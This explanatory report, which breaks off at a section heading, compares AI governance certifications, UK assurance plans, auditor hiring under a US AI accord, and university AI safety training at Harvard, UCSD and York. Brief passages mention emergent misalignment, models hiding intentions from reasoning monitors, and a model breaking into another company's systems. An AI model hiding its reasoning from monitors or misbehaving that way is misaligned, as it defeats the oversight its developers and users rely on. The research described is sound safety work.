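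AIGP holders renew every two years without another exam. According to the AIGP handbook, they need 20 credits of continuing education per term, and those who aren't IAPP members must also pay $250. The 2026 study guide, however, calls the 20 credits an annual requirement. An hour of AI podcasts or web conferences earns one credit, up to 12 per term, so someone could meet the handbook's requirement with 12 hours of podcasts and eight hours at an IAPP conference. University study earns three credits per academic credit hour, up to a maximum of 12, so a course worth four credit hours reaches the limit.

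Renewing a certification is some evidence that a holder has stayed in contact with the subject, but little evidence that their knowledge is current. The IAPP asks only a random sample of holders for proof of their activities. It can revoke a certification for unpaid fees, missing credits, cheating or misconduct, and it requires holders to accept only work they can reasonably expect to do competently. It would be useful to know how often the IAPP has enforced this competence rule.

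### ISACA's AAISM and its entry requirement

The AIGP has no entry requirements. ISACA, an association for people who audit, secure and manage information systems, set one for its Advanced in AI Security Management certification (AAISM). At the launch in 2025, only people who already held ISACA's Certified Information Security Manager certification (CISM) or ISC2's CISSP were eligible. Both normally require five years of relevant work.

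An employer can learn as much from a certification's entry requirement as from its exam. In the invented example from the first section, 30% of candidates were competent, as were 37% of those who passed the lenient Exam A. If an experience requirement excluded most of the incompetent candidates, so that 80% of the remaining candidates were competent, 84% of those who passed Exam A would be competent. That is higher than the 77% for the strict Exam B with no entry requirement.

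But most of that 84% comes from the earlier certification. An employer who sees "CISM" on an application already knows that the applicant comes from the stronger pool. Exam A raises the share only from 80% to 84%, while Exam B would raise it to 97%. So the AAISM's value to someone hiring an experienced security manager depends on how well its exam separates managers who understand AI from those who don't, and the employer can't judge that from the entry rule. The rule also excludes machine-learning engineers who know a great deal about attacks on models but have never earned a general security certification.

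In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*, a cybersecurity professional recommends the AAISM for security leaders and governance, risk and compliance staff. The writer also advises readers to study statistics and build a very small model themselves, to get a sense of how models make predictions. That seems sensible, since someone could learn terms like "data poisoning" and "model drift" without having seen either happen.

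ISACA has related certifications for auditors (AAIA) and risk specialists (AAIR). *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA is also testing a governance certification for release in early 2027. This certification will compete more directly with the AIGP, and employers will have to compare an existing exam with a new one on the same subject that has no track record.

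### Which AI credentials have accreditation

The IAPP's general handbook states that its AI governance certification, the AIGP, is not accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), though it adds that the AIGP follows the same policies and procedures as the accredited exams. In June 2026, the IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* listed four certifications that ANAB had accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. All four concern privacy: the CIPP/E and CIPP/US cover European and American law, the CIPM covers management, and the CIPT covers technology. The IAPP listed the same four in September.

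That may well be true, and it would be some reassurance, because an organisation that has passed the assessment for four exams knows how to run a fifth. But the IAPP's own statement is the only evidence an outsider has. The *Certified AI Governance Professional (AIGP) Certification Guide*, published by the training company QA, calls the AIGP "the world's first accredited AI governance credential". An employer who relied on that page would think an assessor had examined the AIGP, although the IAPP writes that none has.

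TRECCERT, a smaller international certification body, announced that ANAB had accredited its Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor certifications for ISO/IEC 42001, and the announcement includes a statement from ANAB confirming this. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. TRECCERT says its certifications are the first for this standard to be accredited by a national body. They normally cost €699 each, and candidates take them online under remote supervision.

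The accreditation covers a narrow skill. A lead auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a company has a working system for managing AI and follows it, not whether a particular model is dangerous.

Other issuers use the same job title. Certiprof sells an "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor" certification based on a one-hour exam of 40 multiple-choice questions. The company claims in a press release that candidates who master the subject will "secure international accreditation", but nobody accredits candidates, and the release names no accreditor. Two applicants could therefore list the same credential even if an outside assessor has reviewed only one of the exams. Employers need the issuer's name as well as the title, and should look up the exact certification in the accreditor's directory. They should also check the AAISM this way, because an issuer's older accreditations do not extend to its new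 exams.

### Why new certifications wait

Accreditors want evidence that an exam works, and much of that evidence comes from candidates' answers. The IAPP's smallest privacy certifications, the Canadian and Asian ones, "do not have the test data to pursue accreditation", according to the IAPP's page at a digital badge service.

The two figures that matter for each question are the share of candidates who answer correctly, which measures its difficulty, and the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the whole exam. A question with a correlation near zero does not separate strong candidates from weak ones, and a negative correlation often means that the answer key is wrong or the wording misleads people who know the subject. Suppose 70% of candidates get a question right and the correlation is 0.2, which is usable but not impressive. The table gives the range within which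 the true values probably lie (a 95% confidence interval).

| Candidates so far | Share who would answer correctly | Correlation with the whole exam |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% to 83% | −0.08 to 0.45 |
| 200 | 64% to 76% | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 0.14 to 0.26 |

After 50 candidates, the issuer cannot tell whether any given exam question is excellent or harmful, so it cannot judge the pass mark either. Issuers of AI certifications should replace questions often, but they then have to collect much of the response data again.

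A shortage of data may not fully explain why the AIGP lacks accreditation, since its exam has been running for more than two years. The IAPP does not appear to have given a reason. TRECCERT's success shows that a new subject does not rule out accreditation. Applying also takes money and staff time, and an issuer whose exam already sells well without accreditation has less reason to apply soon.

### Job performance

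Even a fully accredited exam leaves the employer's main question open, because the assessor never sees how holders do their jobs.

The IAPP awards its certifications "based solely on exam results rather than a subjective application process", according to its *Certification Candidate Appeal Form* (2022). This protects candidates from favouritism, but it also means that nobody reads an impact assessment the candidate has written or asks a former manager about them. The AIGP exam is multiple-choice and has no entry requirements, so it cannot establish experience, although the AIGP handbook describes it as a way to determine "professional competence and experience".

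One question on ANSI's list for universities is whether certified people earn more or find jobs more easily. Those figures would help a student decide whether to pay the fee, but they could mislead an employer. In Spence's model, a signal can raise pay without raising productivity, so a salary premium for AIGP holders might show only that recruiters search for the certification.

An employer could test a certification directly by planting ten known faults in the documents for an AI system, such as a missing consent record or a test on the wrong population, and asking certified and uncertified staff with similar experience to review them. If certified staff found more faults, the certification would at least help identify better reviewers. Preparing for the exam might not have made them better, though, since people who seek out certifications may have been more diligent to begin with. To measure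 the effect of preparation, an employer would have to choose at random who prepares for the exam and compare the groups afterwards. Neither the IAPP nor ISACA appears to have published a study of either kind for its AI certifications.

### The UK's plan for an AI assurance profession

Companies increasingly pay outside firms for AI assurance, which means measuring and reporting whether AI systems are trustworthy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people in the UK and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It found that the quality of these firms' services was unclear. Certifications in AI assurance existed, but their quality was also hard to judge, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, had not accredited any of the issuers.

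The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Option | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | Firms can show that their staff have the right skills | Depends on courses and qualifications that are mostly missing, and the boundaries of the profession are unclear |
| Certify processes, such as a bias audit | Customers know what they are buying, whichever firm they use | Slow and expensive, and methods are still changing |
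| Accredit firms | Customers get a mark of credibility and a register to search | Few standards to assess firms against, and their services vary widely |

It chose to start by certifying people rather than processes. It noted that in cybersecurity, certification under one set of criteria took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. It also raised the concern that certifying a method would imply a consensus among experts that did not exist.

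That last objection also applies to certifying people. If experts disagree about how to audit a model for bias, they will also disagree about which answers a bias auditor should give in an exam. The government partly allowed for this by planning to introduce certification or registration only after a consortium had written a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and an account of the information that assurance firms need from clients. Either scheme might begin with AI auditing, which the government considered relatively mature.

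The roadmap describes professional certification as a chance to develop expertise, which sounds closer to a course. Registration would involve checking a person's existing skills, knowledge and experience against professional standards, so it would give employers some of the evidence about past work that the AIGP lacks.

Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, suggested that the framework would need to cover both shared and specialist skills. All auditors had to understand risks, regulation and effects on society. Those who assess a company's governance also needed leadership and strategy skills, and those who test systems needed deep technical knowledge. Firms were training auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. The government thought the IAPP's AI governance certification might supply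 some of the relevant skills, but found no clear route into auditing.

*Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, quotes a practitioner named Miller: "There's no university course for this." This looks like an opening for universities. They already teach AI governance, so the gap she describes is probably in practical assurance work. Academic departments would find that work the hardest to teach without companies willing to open their systems to students.

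The consortium started work in June 2026 for an initial year. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the founding members include BCS (the chartered institute for IT, which leads the group), UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. No university joined as an institution, but Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, is a member as an independent expert. techUK, the trade association that runs the industry advisory group, wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

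Some consortium members have a stake in the outcome. BCS, which already sells certificates, had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it was asked to lead the work. BSI sells assessments of AI, and in October 2026 it launched three more, covering biometric systems, applications built on language models, and the management of a product's risks (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These bodies' knowledge of standards strengthens the consortium, but they could gain from a framework that required more certificates than the work needs, so the published version should explain why each requirement is there.

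Progress since then has been modest. In September, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported a speech in which BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, spoke of helping to build "some of the foundations for this emerging profession". Logan also said that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethics training or certification in AI, though people who already belong to a professional body are likely to value credentials more than most. On 1 December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". The consortium has not launched a certification, and an employer hiring an AI auditor in Britain still has to judge the existing credentials one at a time.

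UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. This will help customers choose a certified supplier, but employers will not be able to use it to judge whether an individual auditor is competent.

### Auditors for the White House Accord

In the United States, demand for auditors has come before any such framework. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

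At a meeting on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. They also agreed to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards that an audit would check.

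Neither the Accord nor the December timetable sets any qualification for these auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the agreement as part of a light regulatory approach that the president called "self-policing". A company may therefore choose and pay its own auditor and decide what expertise is enough.

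One argument for leaving qualifications open is that the people best able to test a frontier model may be researchers who have never held a professional certification. Requiring one could replace them with auditors who know the paperwork better than the models. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both groups, but they do different work. An auditor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certification could check whether a company's safety team met, kept records and followed up on problems. Someone else would have to find out whether the monitoring catches a model that breaks into another company's computers, and none of the certifications described here includes a practical test of that skill.

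Six contracts are a small market, and the firms that win them can probably recruit through personal contacts and published research. If insurers, customers or lawmakers began to expect similar audits of many more companies, audit firms would need hundreds of people whose work they had never seen. They would then have a much stronger reason to pay for a credential that helped them identify good candidates.

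## Harvard's AI safety course taught by an OpenAI researcher

CS 2881r, Harvard University's first course on AI safety, sets practical tasks of a kind that the professional certifications leave out. To get a place in autumn 2025, students had to reproduce a published experiment on how language models pick up bad behaviour, and much of their later coursework was similar. Their teacher, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, also works for OpenAI. An employer may wonder whether an AI model could have done the students' experiments for them, and whether they heard a fair account of AI companies.

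### Barak's two jobs

Barak is one of three Catalyst Professors at Harvard. The university created this part-time post in 2024 so that senior faculty could take jobs in industry and keep teaching. Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) reports that he took up the post in autumn 2025 and works on safety and alignment as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The other two work at Google Research and at Vertex, a drug company.

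Barak's job at OpenAI made the course more attractive. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, gives his industry expertise as one of Jay's reasons for enrolling. Jay helps run a student AI safety group at Harvard. Barak could also ask colleagues to lecture. One student thanked him for providing OpenAI credits, which pay for use of the company's models, but neither Harvard nor Barak appears to have published how much the credits were worth or who paid for them.

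The course may also have benefited OpenAI. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) describes an exercise in which students wrote their own specifications for how an AI model should behave. Barak thought the discussion might inform future changes to the model spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should act. The company also became better known to a class of possible recruits.

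Students pay their fees to Harvard, so OpenAI has little reason to want lenient marking. If it hopes to hire from the class, it should prefer accurate marks. The conflict of interest mainly concerns what the course teaches about AI companies and their methods.

### Getting a place

In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. About half of the students were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students. The staff chose them based on their background, interest and score on the entry task, "Homework Zero".

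Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) set that task, with a deadline a month before the first class. Applicants had to replicate a variant of a paper by Betley and colleagues on emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Barak supplied code and instructions, and offered each applicant up to $40 for computing costs.

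Admission to the course is therefore some evidence of ability before any teaching starts, much as the AAISM's entry rule is evidence of experience. The strength of this evidence is unclear because Rinberg does not report how many of the 274 people attempted the task or what score they needed.

### The coursework

The class met once a week for nearly three hours. Groups of about four students could volunteer, for no credit, to run a small experiment related to that week's lecture and present the results. The main assignments were a mini-project and a final project. For the mini-project, students reproduced one of five suggested papers with a small change of their own, such as a different model or dataset.

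For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. Each group wrote a paper of five to ten pages in the style of a machine-learning conference and presented a poster. Groups could extend a replication or try something more original. Markers judged the more original projects on how the work might improve safety, how well the students had designed their tests, and whether they knew the existing research. Groups could claim about $500 for computing, though most spent much less. The class produced about 23 projects in roughly a month, and several students wanted more time.

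### How a replication works as an exam

Rinberg wanted assignments that were hard to do and easy to verify, and thought reproducing a paper's main figure came fairly close. A student has to get the model and data, train the model with suitable settings, write a test of its behaviour, run the test enough times and plot the results. A mistake at any step can spoil the figure. The marker only has to compare the student's figure with the published one and look through the code.

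The published figure serves as the answer key, so the teacher does not have to write one. New papers also keep the exam current, which is difficult for an issuer that must test each multiple-choice question on hundreds of candidates.

The marker still has to decide how closely a student's result must match the paper's. One student complained that their group did not know this and had to ask shortly before the deadline. Suppose a paper reports that a model gave harmful answers to 20% of test questions, and a student's replication finds 14%. If the student asked 100 questions, the true rate probably lies between 7% and 21%, so the result is consistent with the paper. If the student asked 1,000, the range is 12% to 16%, and the two experiments must differ in some way.

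That difference could be the student's mistake, or it could mean that the original result holds only under narrow conditions. One project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) tested Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have planted in its internal activity. The students got a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to do this 20% of the time, but its success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They also found that the model could classify how strongly they had planted the concept, with up to 70% accuracy. A marker who checked only the 20% figure would have missed the most useful parts of this work. Rinberg thinks universities should do more work of this kind, because many AI safety papers report that something worked without establishing when it stops working.

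### What coding agents change

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself. Many papers come with public code, which an agent can download, repair and run until the code produces the right figure. The figure is still easy to check, but it is no longer evidence that the student could have made it.

The course did not forbid this. In the syllabus, *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could and said he would expect more ambitious work in return. Rinberg relied on the students' own additions to make them do more than run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on somebody else's program. He considered this decent protection for 2025 but thought AI tools might later make it too easy. Agents have since improved a great deal and can now suggest and run the additions as well.

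As with TAISE's open-book exam, allowing these tools makes the task more like real work, but doesn't show whether a student would notice that an agent had run the wrong experiment. An examiner could test for this by meeting students one at a time and asking what would happen to the result with half the training data. A student who had left everything to an agent would struggle to answer. Rinberg already held 30-minute meetings with project groups, and found that he could quickly tell how they were doing. Individual meetings would also help show which of the four students in a group understood their paper. Twenty minutes each for 70 students comes to about 23 hours, or about six hours for each of the four teaching assistants.

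Harvard has put 19 of the final projects online, many with the students' names, so employers can hold the same conversation themselves. An interviewer who reads a project and asks the applicant to defend a choice in it will learn more than from the grade, which the staff played down.

### What students thought of it

In its evaluation of the course, Harvard (2025) counts 65 students, of whom 44 (68%) responded. Fewer answered each question.

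| Question, scored from 1 to 5 | Answers | Share of the class | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 54% | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Assignments | 32 | 49% | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 49% | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Difficulty (5 = very difficult) | 32 | 49% | 2.78 | Not given |

These scores suggest that the course was popular, but they measure satisfaction rather than learning. The 30 students who did not rate the course overall would have had to give it an average of about 3.5 to bring the class average down to the department's mean. But students who had competed for a place were likely to enjoy the subject, and the department's mean is also missing some answers.

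The low score for feedback is weak evidence of a problem, since a single student changing "unsatisfactory" to "very good" would have closed the gap. The comments are more informative. Some students described the feedback as thorough, while others said they received hardly any. Barak scored above the department's mean as an instructor, but below it for being available outside class (4.04 against 4.27, from 24 answers). His second job or the size of the class could explain the lower score.

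The difficulty score is more relevant to an employer. Ten of the 32 students called the course easy or very easy, and five called it difficult. The students spent an average of five and a half hours a week on it outside class. In Spence's model, an easy course is a weak signal of ability. But everyone in this class had passed the entry task, so the score of 2.78 could mean the course was undemanding or the students were strong.

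Of the 32 people who answered, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much". Some, like Jay, were already committed to the field. With so many people interested, Harvard could have admitted borderline applicants by lottery, then asked both those admitted and those rejected to reproduce the same new experiment at the end of term. Comparing the two groups' results would have shown what the course added.

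### Industry work "as gospel"

Barak raised the conflict of interest himself. In his syllabus, he discloses his OpenAI job and invites anyone troubled by it to contact him, the other staff or the engineering school's administration. He also encourages students to use several companies' models and writes that he would consider it a success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. Partway through the term, he wrote that he was trying to include other perspectives but was not yet sure how well he was succeeding. He explained that OpenAI speakers were easier to get and that he knew the company's methods best.

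One student wrote in the evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work is speculative, and that the class should have spent far more time arguing about it. The student also objected to Barak recording almost every meeting and posting it on YouTube, because this would keep discussions from becoming too controversial.

Of the 29 students who answered a question about expressing their views on controversial topics, 27 said they felt comfortable doing so. But Rinberg also ran a separate survey, which 21 students answered, and had ChatGPT summarise the results. He reports that students had a fairly strong desire for more time to question the guest speakers and challenge contested claims, and that a few felt recording dampened discussion.

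The recordings also let outsiders check what Barak taught, which is impossible for most university courses. He could keep most of that benefit by recording the lecture but not the discussion. He already agreed not to record outside speakers who objected.

The choice of speakers only partly addresses the complaint. Barak's syllabus and mid-term post name 11 guests. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other three came from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which study AI risks. Seven of the 11 were from outside OpenAI, but eight worked for companies that build advanced models. A speaker from Anthropic may well correct a bias towards OpenAI's methods, but is less likely to argue that neither company should be building these models.

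Commenters on Rinberg's post disagreed about how much this matters. One quoted an OpenAI blog about developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The commenter considered this extremely dangerous and feared that courses close to the company would skip it and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies. Another replied that a link to OpenAI was acceptable if the teacher made clear that many reasonable people find the companies' conduct irresponsible, and was fairly willing to trust Barak on this. That commenter worried more that computer science departments rarely hire the people most concerned about AI, so those people seldom get to teach.

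One whole lecture covered recursive self-improvement, with readings on both sides of whether it could cause an explosion in AI capabilities. Barak had also asked the public what to teach, and his *Call for suggestions* (2025) proposed covering surveillance, arms races and loss of control, among other dangers. Students could reach conclusions that were awkward for the industry. OpenAI researchers have promoted monitoring models' written reasoning as a safety method, but one group of students found that models could hide their intentions while writing out their reasoning, and called such monitoring "fundamentally brittle".

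A tilt towards industry methods should matter little to a laboratory that uses them, but it matters more to a regulator or an audit firm, which needs people who will doubt what AI companies tell them. Such an employer could ask applicants what is wrong with a company's published safety claim.

### A company's tools without its staff

In the same term, a company supported an AI safety course at the University of California San Diego without supplying the teacher. In the syllabus, *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*, Wang (2025) thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to Tinker, its service for training existing models further. The syllabus adds that recognising the sponsor "does not influence grading, content, or academic policies".

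The promise about grading is easy to believe, because Thinking Machines gains nothing from a student's mark. The promise about content is harder to keep completely, because the company's support, according to Wang, helped make the practical homework, demonstrations and projects possible. Students who learn to train models with Tinker may also keep using it at work, so the company has a good reason to provide it for free. Medicine has gone further than such promises, with detailed rules on how drug companies may fund doctors' education.

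Teachers without a sponsor also have preferences that can shape a course. Wang has published research on watermarking, which marks text or images so that software can recognise them as AI-generated, and the subject took up three of the 16 lectures. Most employers would probably have chosen fewer.

San Diego's assessment has one advantage over Harvard's, a closed-book quiz in class that neither a teammate nor a coding agent can take for the student. The quiz counts for 25% of the grade, but homework done in groups of four counts for 40% and the project for another 25%. A student with full marks for everything else could get every quiz question wrong and still score 75%, so an employer would learn more from the quiz mark alone than from the overall grade.

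### Harvard's rules on outside jobs

Barak disclosed the conflict to students, but somebody at Harvard also had to decide that it was acceptable. The Harvard Gazette describes the Catalyst Professorship as open to distinguished faculty in any discipline who continue teaching. It doesn't mention how many hours they may work for a company, whether they may hold its shares, or who reviews a course on a subject in which the company has a stake. Harvard may still have rules on these points.

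Harvard Medical School allows biomedical company executives who teach Harvard students for at least 50 hours a year to be part-time lecturers or senior lecturers, but not ordinary professors. The rule does not cover Barak, who belongs to the engineering school and is not an executive.

Harvard's links with AI companies extend beyond individual courses. In October 2026 the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had recently been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to models including Anthropic's Claude. He remains on the faculty's AI committee. Nothing in the report suggests that he acted improperly, but if the committee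 ever compares Claude with a rival product, his colleagues will need to know whether he takes part.

### The second year and the offer to other universities

The course is running again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) has published students' notes on the first six lectures, and some of the guests come from further outside the industry than last year's. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones took the economics session, which OpenAI's chief economist gave in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and has criticised it publicly, spoke about recursive self-improvement with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These choices partly answer the "gospel" complaint, but Harvard has not yet published an evaluation of the second year.

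Other universities may soon copy the course. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, offered in a reply to Rinberg's post to help lecturers and graduate students who want to run a version of it, possibly by paying administrative costs. Rinberg thinks the course could work without famous guests. He is less sure it could work without assistants willing to spend a great deal of time on it, as he did. Money for staff might help with that.

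The same organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, published terms for grants to develop university courses, including courses on AI alignment. A mid-career lecturer could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000, which could pay for summer salary, release from other teaching, graduate assistants and guest speakers (up to $10,000). Open Philanthropy chose the topics it would fund but welcomed critical approaches and did not hold lecturers to the outlines they submitted. A funder like this doesn't sell AI models but wants more people to take AI risks seriously, so a lecturer hoping for a second grant might hesitate to conclude that the risks are small.

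After the course, grantees had to send in the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and, where the university allowed it, a copy of the final exam or paper. The terms did not require grantees to report how well students had done on it.

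## The University of York's doctoral centre in safe AI and its industry partners

The University of York runs a doctoral centre in safe AI called SAINTS. The state pays for the students, and companies, hospitals and regulators help train them. Each student spends four years on a research problem and then defends the result before examiners, at least one of whom comes from outside the university. These partners have no advertised role in the examination, but they can influence the choice of research problem years earlier.

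The centre's funding comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research. At the end of October 2023, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 doctoral centres in AI, including York's. An equal split would give York £9.75 million, or about £160,000 for each of the 60 researchers it plans to train. The researchers join in five yearly groups of about 12, and the first group started in September 2024.

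York mostly uses "safe AI" to mean safety assurance, which involves gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and keeping that evidence up to date. The centre's bid, as summarised by UKRI (2023), gives the example of an AI service that screens people for cancer. Its developers would have to keep changing it as medical knowledge advances, without making it less safe or less fair. The staff who use it would change too, and might start trusting it with decisions they used to check.

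The centre grew out of a programme on the safety of autonomous systems that York and a charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation, set up in 2018. According to the foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, the team running the programme saw a need for more people with doctorates in the subject. In *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the foundation values its grant for the wider partnership at £13.9 million over 2017 to 2028.

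Students therefore join a group that already has its own methods. The centre's director, Ibrahim Habli, or his colleague Colin Paterson wrote or co-wrote six of the first 12 papers York suggests to applicants. This is natural for a group with years of work behind it, but it could bias the teaching towards the group's own methods even if no company were involved.

### What partners do

The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance* lists 35 partners, including Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems, BT, an ambulance service, an insurer and three government regulators. None of them is a leading developer of AI models, so York has less reason than Harvard's course to be lenient with those developers. But students may well study products made by the car and defence companies on the list.

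| Stage | What partners contribute | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | No advertised role | York academics |
| Choice of problem | Practical problems, data and case studies | The student and supervisors |
| Supervision | Mentors and industry experts | The university |
| Placement | A temporary place in the organisation | The partner and the university |
| Examination | No advertised role | The examiners |
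| First job | Vacancies for some graduates | The partner |

NATS, which provides air traffic control in Britain, joined the centre because it wants AI tools to support its controllers and must show that the tools are safe, as its systems need approval, according to its research manager, Sarah Dow, in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*. NATS and York had already spent five years on joint projects, and Dow thinks the centre "clearly reflects our research interests".

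Academics, not NATS, choose the students. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI* explains that they read anonymised applications, then watch candidates work in groups and interview them. Students agree on a project with their supervisors after York has made its offer, rather than proposing one when they apply. The choice depends partly on which datasets and case studies are available, according to the University of York's *Frequently asked questions*.

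This gives partners their best chance to influence the research. If NATS offered recordings of controllers using a new AI tool for a few weeks, a student could study how quickly controllers notice the tool's mistakes. It may be more important to know whether controllers lose their own skills after years of relying on the tool, but that would take years of records. The student might sensibly choose the project that already has data, so NATS could influence the research without forbidding anything.

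Once the research starts, someone from NATS might join the supervision team, since York's bid promised industry experts on those teams. The student might also work at NATS for a time, which York calls a research exchange. After their placements, students write reflections on responsible AI with help from a member of staff. York does not appear to have published any of these reflections or described a student's placement at NATS.

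NATS would gain from a thesis that helped it win approval for a new tool, so it might prefer reassuring results. But it would also bear much of the blame for a collision, which gives it a strong reason to find faults early. A partner that sells a component but never operates it has less reason to look for faults.

Partners also gain reputation. The University of York's *Join SAINTS as a partner* tells organisations that joining will "demonstrate your commitment to the advancement of safe AI practices". York does not advertise any inspection of a partner's products, so customers should not treat membership as evidence that those products are safe.

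NATS has a larger role at the University of Exeter, where it and the university launched a doctoral centre in April 2025 (NATS, 2025). The programme is worth over £1 million, much of it public money, and offered places to ten students from that October. The students split their time between Exeter and NATS, and all work on air traffic, including ways to use airspace more efficiently. A student who found NATS's problems too narrow would probably have to leave the Exeter centre, but at York could try to work with a hospital instead.

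Some other centres funded in the same round as York's describe the companies' role more explicitly. In its bid, Heriot-Watt University promised that industry partners would "define real-world problems" for students and provide cash for studentships. According to AI4BI CDT's *Partner with our CDT*, the University of Edinburgh's biomedical centre is looking for companies to sponsor projects that start in 2027 and develops those projects jointly with its partners.

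### Money and contracts

UKRI reports that the 12 centres raised a further £110 million from partners, in cash and in-kind contributions such as expertise and the use of facilities. It is unclear how much of the £110 million came from companies, because UKRI's bidding guidance (UKRI, 2023) let universities count studentships they paid for themselves as cash contributions. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* gives a clearer breakdown for the previous round, in which £100 million of public money brought in £78 million from project partners and £23 million from universities.

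York does not appear to have published a total for partner contributions to SAINTS, although each partner had to provide a statement of support for the bid. The University of Liverpool's *Partner community* lists over £3.7 million in cash and in-kind contributions for one of its doctoral centres. Such totals are hard to interpret without a breakdown, because the partner and university agree between themselves how to value contributions such as a day of an engineer's time.

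UKRI told bidders in the competition rules that it would judge partners' involvement by the value it added to the training, not by how much money it was worth, so large contributions from partners should not have helped York win its funding. UKRI also pays for all 60 places at York. Students therefore do not need a company sponsor to cover their living costs, which makes it easier for them to turn down a partner's project.

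York does not appear to have published its terms on intellectual property or publication either. A company that lends confidential data will reasonably want to read a student's paper before it is published. If the company could also block the paper, the public might never learn about a fault the student had found, and the student would lose the best evidence of their ability.

UKRI's rules offer some protection. Its standard terms for training grants bar other funders from imposing conditions on a student's award that conflict with UKRI's own. The university must investigate partners before a collaboration starts and have a policy for managing conflicts of interest. UKRI also expects centres to make students' research data open "wherever possible", which leaves room for exceptions in fields like defence. An employer could ask an applicant whether a partner had to approve the thesis or any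 papers from it.

### How York's work is checked

York won its grant in a competition in which UKRI invited 32 bids to the final stage and funded 12. Businesses could support a bid but not lead one, and existing centres got no preference. King's College London already led a UKRI centre in Safe and Trusted AI, but its bid for a new centre on similar subjects failed at the final stage. UKRI could assess only York's plans and staff, because SAINTS had no students yet.

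York assesses students individually and in groups on the courses they take, mostly in the first six months. Supervisors then monitor their research. British universities also normally hold formal progress reviews and can remove students who fall too far behind. These reviews can catch a struggling student, but a well-run project on a question that suits a partner would pass.

Students finish by submitting an 80,000-word thesis. At British universities, at least two examiners, including one from another institution, normally read the thesis and question the student in an oral exam called a viva. Supervisors do not normally examine their own students, which resembles the separation between teaching and examining that ISO/IEC 17024 requires of certification bodies. The viva also makes it harder for students to pass off an AI model's work as their own.

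An external examiner can reject a partner's preferred conclusion if the evidence is weak, and can ask why the student left out an obvious test. But the examiner cannot make NATS release records it withheld, and by then it is too late for the student to take up a more important question. The examiner may also not be a complete outsider, since departments usually nominate examiners and, in a field as small as AI assurance, the examiner may know the supervisor well.

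### The centre in Safe and Trusted AI

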